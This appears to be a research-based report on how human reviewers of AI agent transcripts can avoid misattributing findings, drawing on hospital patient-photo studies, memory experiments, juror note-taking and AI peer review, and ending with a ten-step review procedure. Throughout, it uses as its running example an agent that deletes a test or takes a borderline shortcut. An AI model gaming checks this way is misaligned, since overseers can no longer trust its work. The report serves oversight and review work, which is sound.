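A photograph in the patient's record adds no time to ordering. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* (Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues, 2020) covers about 2.6 million orders at an emergency department in Boston. Clinicians made 133 apparent wrong-patient orders per 100,000 when the record had a photograph and 186 when it did not. After adjusting for differences between patients, clinicians and shifts, the odds of such an order were 43% lower with a photograph.

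This was not a randomised trial, so the photographs may not explain the whole difference. For example, the most seriously ill patients were less likely to have a photograph, and clinicians made fewer of these errors with those patients. That would have made photographs look less effective than they were, although other differences could have had the opposite effect. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found that photographs were associated with 40% lower odds of these events in a children's hospital system, also without randomisation. AHRQ, a US health research agency, has funded a randomised trial, which it describes in *Leveraging Health IT to Test Solutions That Are Replicable*.

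Distinctive names may help reviewers tell transcripts apart. Hospitals used to give newborns temporary names such as Babygirl Jackson and Babygirl Johnson, which are easy to confuse in a list. After one intensive care unit added the mothers' first names, giving Wendysgirl Jackson and Brendagirl Johnson, the odds of an apparent wrong-patient order fell by 36%, Columbia University reports, though other things may also have changed between the two periods.

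Review software often identifies runs by long numbers that differ in only a few digits. Short names based on the task, such as "invoice-parser" or "login-timeout", might be easier to tell apart. They would help least when several agents attempt the same task, because those runs would share a name. The software could add a random word to each name, but nobody appears to have tested whether reviewers would remember it.

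### Limiting what is open

Limiting clinicians to one open patient record also failed to reduce errors in a randomised trial by Adelman and other researchers, *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019). Guidance for US hospitals used to recommend this limit to keep clinicians from using the wrong record. Becker's Hospital Review reports that clinicians limited to one record made 90.7 errors per 100,000 ordering sessions, and those allowed up to four made 88.0. According to The Hospitalist, the difference was not significant in any of the settings the researchers examined.

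The trial was a weaker test than its design suggests. Clinicians who could open four records had only one open in 66% of their sessions, so both groups mostly worked the same way. The trial could therefore have missed a benefit for people who switch between several records. Salmasian and colleagues found slightly higher odds of an error when clinicians had more workspaces open, but those clinicians may simply have been busier.

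The limit also caused problems. Some clinicians got around it by using a colleague's login or giving orders verbally, and the updated guidance that Weatherford and colleagues describe no longer recommends the limit. A similar limit would be a bigger problem for reviewers, because they could no longer put two transcripts side by side. It makes more sense to let them open several and show clearly which one will receive the verdict.

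### Colour, typeface and position

People often remember where on a page they read something, even when they have forgotten what it said. Ernst Rothkopf found in 1971 that readers could place facts on the page better than chance, although he hadn't asked them to notice the positions. Gero and colleagues chose a grid partly for this reason. A viewer that always puts model A on the left and model B on the right could give reviewers a similar clue to which model wrote a passage. Scrolling probably weakens the clue, since a passage no longer has one fixed place on the screen.

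A distinctive appearance helps only if it separates the sources that the reviewer might confuse. Jason Arndt and Lynne Reder reported in 2003 that, in experiments with word lists, people falsely recognised fewer related words when each studied word had its own unusual typeface than when related words shared one. If all thirty of model A's transcripts are blue, the colour may help a reviewer remember that A deleted a test, but not which transcript shows the deletion.

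Colour is best kept for the distinction that matters most in the report, which is often the model. Giving every transcript its own colour would not work. Gero and colleagues used at most 12 colours to mark exact matches, and users still found some of the colours too similar. Extra highlighting can also make reading harder. The *DxHF* paper cites research in which people read better when fewer words were highlighted.

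If every page names the model, a reviewer who thinks model A is careless may judge its transcripts more harshly. The software could call the models Blue and Orange until she has finished, so that she can tell them apart without knowing which is which. She won't start with an opinion of Blue, though she may form one as she reads.

### When source labels work

The experiments with a labelled AI text and with trivia websites suggested that readers often overlook or forget a text's source even when the page shows it. The hospital trial suggests that people use a label more reliably when they have to do something with it.

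The timing of a label also matters. In a 2021 experiment, Nadia Brashier, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed people the words "true" or "false" before, during or after reading news headlines. A week later, labels shown after the headline had reduced mistakes about its accuracy by about 25%, compared with 9% for labels shown during reading and 6% for those shown before. These labels were about accuracy rather than source, so the same pattern may not hold for labels that name a model. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a label at the top of a transcript is enough.

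The software could label every passage a reviewer copies into her notes, so that she doesn't have to remember where it came from when she writes. The label would include the model, the run, a link to the source, and whether the passage came from the transcript, the AI summary or her own comments. If she copies "the agent asked permission" from the summary, her notes would still show the next day that it came from there, and she could open the transcript to check. This wouldn't help with sentences she writes from memory, because the software would have no source to attach.

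## Which changes to the review procedure help?

Besides the interface, a team can change the questions a reviewer answers, when she makes notes, her reading order, and which checks she shares with a colleague or an AI model. Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these changes reduces source errors in AI review, so the evidence comes from memory experiments, mock juries, and research on search engines and scientific peer review.

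### "Which output was this in?"

A reviewer can answer "Did you see an agent ask permission?" from familiarity alone, so she may say yes even if she only read about it in an AI summary. To answer "Which output was this in?", she has to remember something about the source, and she may realise that she can't.

In 1989, the psychologists Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson tested a similar question in an experiment that Nuest (1993) describes and repeats in *And That's the Way It Was?*. People saw a picture of four people in a cluttered office and then read a description of about 400 words. For some of them, the description mentioned eight objects that weren't in the picture. In the memory test, half of the participants said yes or no to whether each of 32 objects had been in the picture. The other half chose "picture", "text", "both" or "neither" for each object. The misleading description led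 the yes-or-no group to report objects they had only read about, but it had no such effect on the group that had to name the source.

Lindsay and Johnson ran the test straight after the reading. Nuest left a week between the picture and the description, and compared 99 students with strong or weak visual imagination. Of the eight objects that only the misleading description mentioned, students on average attributed this many to the picture:

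| Imagination and question | Read misleading text | Read accurate text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, yes or no | 3.33 | 1.91 | +1.42 |
| Strong, name the source | 1.71 | 0.83 | +0.88 |
| Weak, yes or no | 1.78 | 1.56 | +0.22 |
| Weak, name the source | 0.86 | 1.00 | −0.14 |

Nuest concludes that the source question stopped the misleading text from having an effect, but the figures support only a weaker claim. Students who had to name the source attributed fewer of these objects to the picture, whichever text they had read. The misleading text may also have influenced them less, but that difference was far from significant. Nuest also seems to have counted only the answer "picture", so a student who wrongly answered "both" would not have counted as misled.

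The source question also made students more reluctant to trust their correct memories. Of the eight objects that were only in the picture, they attributed 2.24 on average to the picture, compared with 3.48 for students who answered yes or no. A reviewer might also start to doubt a deletion that she did see. This does little harm if she then opens the transcript, but she would lose a true finding if she dropped the deletion without checking.

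Two similar transcripts are much harder to tell apart than a picture and a text, and thinking harder may not help. The reviewer should therefore be able to answer "I don't know" and look up the source.

A reviewer needs to be able to name several outputs as the source of one item. *Retrieval Can Increase or Decrease Suggestibility Depending on How Memory is Tested* reports that an earlier memory test helped people tell sources apart when each item had only one source, but made them confuse sources more when some items had appeared in several. Stock phrases and recycled arguments appear in many transcripts, so repeatedly quizzing reviewers about them could increase source confusion.

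A general warning to distrust AI summaries is a poor substitute for the source question, and it can backfire. Smołka and Rubínová describe a "tainted truth effect", in which people who have been warned about someone's account reject correct details because they appeared in it. A warned reviewer might discard a true finding just because it also appeared in the summary.

### Writing down the words and the run

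If a reviewer copies the exact words and the name of the run while the transcript is open, she doesn't have to remember the source. For example, she might note "login-timeout, run 41", paste in the command that deleted the test, and add on a separate line that she thinks the deletion was deliberate. The next day, she can see which part came from the transcript and which part she inferred.

When a reviewer takes notes on a passage, a quotation is better than a paraphrase because she can search for the exact words. If she enters the wrong run number, the search will find the right one, unless several runs contain those words. It also helps to note whether she, a colleague or an AI assistant found the passage, since people easily mistake an assistant's idea for their own.

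Research on jurors offers some support for taking notes. *The impact of individual differences on jurors’ note taking during trials* reports that mock jurors who took notes recalled about 24 correct details of a trial, compared with 17 for those who took none. *The Impact of Prior Trial Experience on Mock Jurors’ Note Taking* adds that jurors remember more when they write down more of the evidence.

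Jurors who could consult their notes during the memory test recalled no more than note-takers who could not. Taking notes seems to have helped mainly because people paid closer attention or rehearsed what they wrote. A run number, by contrast, helps a reviewer only when she looks it up. The juror studies measured how much people recalled, not whether they knew which witness had said it, and the earlier studies covered only a single trial. A juror with accurate notes that left out the witnesses' names would still have to remember who said what.

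Writing takes time and can distract the reviewer. In the simulated police interviews, people remembered slightly fewer details if they wrote questions while watching the witnesses. A reviewer can stop reading a transcript while she writes, so the distraction should matter less to her. She could also write only about passages she might cite, though she may not know that a remark in transcript 9 was important until she reads transcript 44.

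### Order and batch size

Reading similar outputs together may make verdicts more consistent. Scholer and colleagues found that assessors tended to judge two copies of a document alike when they had seen a similar document shortly before the second copy. This pattern appeared in 55 web topics, and the opposite appeared in 33.

Grouping similar transcripts has a drawback because assessors tended to repeat their last verdict, so one harsh verdict could lead to several more. A random order puts similar transcripts further apart, which weakens that influence but makes it harder for assessors to remember how they judged the last similar one.

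Reading all of one model's transcripts first is worse for comparing models than mixing the transcripts, because the reviewer's standard may change during the review. Scholer and colleagues ranked search systems twice, once using early judgements and once using late ones. For one web collection, the two rankings agreed at 0.61, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. When they instead split the relevant documents at random, 1,000 times, agreement was always between 0.76 and 0.95. Changing standards may explain only part of this difference.

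A compromise is to group by task and mix the models within each group. Suppose the sixty transcripts cover six tasks, with five runs from each model on each task. The reviewer would read ten transcripts on the first task in random order, then ten on the second. Similar runs would be close together, and any drift in her standards would affect both models about equally. But mixing the models also makes it easier to attribute a detail to the wrong model, so this order only makes sense if she records her findings immediately.

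No experiment appears to show how many outputs a reviewer can read before she makes more mistakes about where her findings came from. Small batches probably help in two ways. If she writes up each task before starting the next, less time passes between reading and reporting. In the invented-facts experiment, a week's delay made source memory much worse. And if she remembers which task a finding came from but not which transcript, she has fewer transcripts to search, say ten rather than sixty.

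The drawback is that she has to commit herself early. She may discover on the fifth task that a habit she accepted on the first is dangerous. At the end, she could reread a few transcripts from the first batch to see whether her standard has changed.

### A second reviewer

A second reviewer helps most when her mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose each of them attributes 10% of findings to the wrong transcript. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about 1% of findings. More generally, if p is the error rate and r the correlation between their errors, the share that both get wrong is

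p² + r × p(1 − p).

With r = 0.3, this is 0.01 + 0.027, or 3.7%. If they check only the cases where just one of them is wrong, they would miss nearly four times as many errors as they expect.

Two reviewers who read the same set of similar outputs can make the same mistakes for several reasons. If transcripts 17 and 41 have the same task and layout, both reviewers will find them hard to tell apart. Both may also have read the same misleading summary, or heard that model A is careless. They could then agree on the wrong transcript, and their agreement would make the finding look well checked.

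The second reviewer should read the transcripts in a different order, so that any influence of one verdict on the next doesn't affect both reviewers in the same way. She also should not see the first reviewer's verdicts or the models' names. Nobody appears to have measured how much these changes lower the correlation between the two reviewers' errors.

Both reviewers should record their findings before they talk. In one of the studies in *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory*, false statements during deliberation affected people's judgement of what had been in the trial evidence, but not what they recalled in answer to questions. A reviewer could similarly hear about a deletion from her colleague and later believe that she had read about it herself. The team would then think that both reviewers had found the deletion when only one had.

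A comparison of models can still be useful when reviewers disagree. Scholer and colleagues describe older research in which assessors often disagreed about individual documents but produced similar rankings of search systems, with an average agreement of 0.9 on the same scale as above. Two reviewers might likewise agree that model B misbehaves more while disagreeing about many of its runs, but a developer couldn't use that agreement to identify which runs to fix.

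Having a colleague reread everything doubles the work. It takes less work for her to open only the passages that the report cites. If she finds that the deletion isn't in transcript 17, she should search for the correct transcript rather than just remove the finding. This check won't catch a fault that the first reviewer left out of the report.

### Planted duplicates and known faults

A team can measure its error rate by slipping items whose correct treatment it already knows into the queue. Scholer and colleagues note that this is common with online crowd workers but not with professional assessors, and they suggest adding duplicates to future test collections.

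A team can check a reviewer's consistency by putting duplicate transcripts in her batch and seeing whether she gives both copies the same verdict. It also needs transcripts with known faults to check her accuracy, because a reviewer who always overlooks deleted tests will judge duplicates consistently but miss the fault both times. To measure source errors, the team could later show her passages from the batch and ask which transcript each one came from.

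A team should mostly duplicate transcripts that contain a fault or a borderline shortcut. It would learn very little from copies of plainly faultless transcripts, because the reviewer will probably pass both the original and the copy. The team also has to remove the copies before it calculates results, or it will count the same misbehaviour twice.

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new procedure can halve the conflict rate from 16% to 8%, the rates for the two ways of judging the TREC-6 documents. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the procedure makes no difference. The number of pairs it needs under each procedure is roughly

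n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.16 × 0.84 + 0.08 × 0.92] / (0.16 − 0.08)².

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. The bracket is 0.208 and the denominator is 0.0064, so n is about 255. A slightly more exact formula gives 258, so the team should plan for about 260 pairs with the old procedure and 260 with the new one.

This assumes the pairs are independent, but results from the same reviewer tend to be similar because some people are more consistent than others. If each reviewer judges m pairs and r is the correlation between the results of two pairs from the same reviewer, the team has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 20 pairs per reviewer and a correlation of only 0.05, it would need about 507 pairs, or about 25 reviewers, per procedure.

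Few teams have that many reviewers. If one person reads sixty transcripts a day plus three copies, even 260 pairs take 87 reviewer-days for each procedure. A smaller check can still reveal a serious problem. If the true conflict rate were 16%, a reviewer would have only a 3% chance of judging 20 pairs without a conflict. Three pairs without a conflict are almost no evidence of a lower rate, because that would happen 59% of the time even at 16%.

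Reviewers may also recognise the copies, particularly in small batches, and repeat their earlier verdicts. The team could change the file and project names in each copy and ask reviewers afterwards whether anything looked familiar. If the team tells reviewers beforehand that the queue contains tests, they may read more carefully than usual, and the measured error rate would then be lower than the rate on ordinary days.

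### Letting an AI model compare the outputs

An AI model could read all sixty transcripts and list the deleted tests and repeated arguments, citing a passage for each. The reviewer would then check those passages and would no longer have to remember one transcript while reading the next.

Current models are good reviewers of scientific papers. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI and human reviews of 124 unpublished papers. The human reviewers were well-paid experts, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the review they received as high or very high quality. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the reviews without knowing who had written them, and former journal editors did the same for a sample.

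The AI reviews beat the human reviews by wide margins on every criterion. They contained no invented sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate. King and Worthington didn't measure whether authors improved their papers more after an AI review. They also asked human editors, partly because an AI judge may favor AI writing.

Two other comparisons had mixed results. Human reviewers of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts above human ones on five of seven criteria.

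In another test, scientists assessed the individual points in each review. According to the project page of CMU Paper Reviewer, an AI reviewing system, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. CMU Paper Reviewer made 4.7 points per paper, and 95.5% of them were good. Two rival systems made 11.1 and 18.6 points per paper, of which just under 60% were good. Multiplying these figures suggests that the rivals made more good points in total, roughly 7 and 11 per paper compared with 4.5. A team looking for rare, serious faults might prefer the longer lists if its reviewers have time to check them.

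These results concern judging one paper at a time. In King and Worthington's experiment, the AI reviewed each paper in a separate session, so it could not confuse one paper with another. A team could do the same by having the model fill in the same form for each transcript in a separate session. Ordinary software would then label each form with the run's name and combine the forms. The model would still need to go through the combined forms to find recycled arguments, but each argument would already be labeled with its run.

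Software can also check that every quotation appears in the run the model cites. This catches invented quotations and wrong run numbers, but not misleading quotations. The words "deleted the test" might come from a plan the agent later abandoned, so the reviewer still needs to read the surrounding steps.

A reviewer will never see a fault that the model failed to cite unless she also reads some transcripts in full. Suppose the model overlooked faults in six of sixty transcripts. If she reads ten at random, she has about a 68% chance of opening at least one of those six. King and Worthington used a judge from a different company than the model that wrote the reviews, and a review team could likewise avoid using a model to check its own runs. Models from different companies still share some mistakes, so this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

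The reviewer can also confuse the model's comparison with the transcripts. In Spearing and colleagues' experiment, errors in an AI-generated report impaired people's memory of the original account. The reviewer should therefore record her own verdict on a transcript before she reads what the model wrote about it. The organisers of AAAI-26, an AI conference, similarly kept AI and human judgments separate by adding one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers.

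### A procedure for the sixty transcripts

The steps below are for a reviewer who reads all sixty transcripts herself and uses the AI comparison as an additional check. "Tested elsewhere" means researchers have tested the main idea in another setting, sometimes for a different purpose.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The software calls the models Blue and Orange, groups the runs by task and mixes the two models within each task. | Untested |
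| 2. A colleague adds three disguised copies and two runs with known faults. | Tested elsewhere, as a way to measure errors |
| 3. The reviewer reads each transcript before its AI summary and records a verdict before opening the next. | Untested |
| 4. She saves a quotation and the run's name with every finding. | Tested elsewhere: notes helped mock jurors recall more |
| 5. For a serious finding, she types the run's name herself. | Tested elsewhere: typing a patient's details reduced wrong-patient orders |
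| 6. When an agent makes a factual claim she may rely on, she notes whether anyone has checked it. | Tested elsewhere: judging accuracy first limited the effect of repetition |
| 7. After each task, she views the ten runs side by side and writes up the differences. | Tested on AI review: students listed more differences between two models |
| 8. An AI model from a third company fills in a form for each run. Software checks its quotations, and she opens every passage that changes a verdict. | AI reviewing tested elsewhere, on scientific papers; this use untested |
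| 9. A second reviewer reads all borderline runs and ten random ones in a different order, and records her verdicts before they talk. | Untested |
| 10. Before a finding goes into the report, the reviewer answers "Which output was this in?" and opens the passage. | Source question tested elsewhere, in memory experiments |

Only one of these steps has been tested on AI review, and even that one has never been tested as a way to reduce source errors. A reviewer with little time should start by saving quotations and run names, which let her confirm each finding in a few seconds during the final check. Otherwise, she may have to search sixty transcripts for a deletion she only vaguely remembers, and she is more likely to trust her memory instead.
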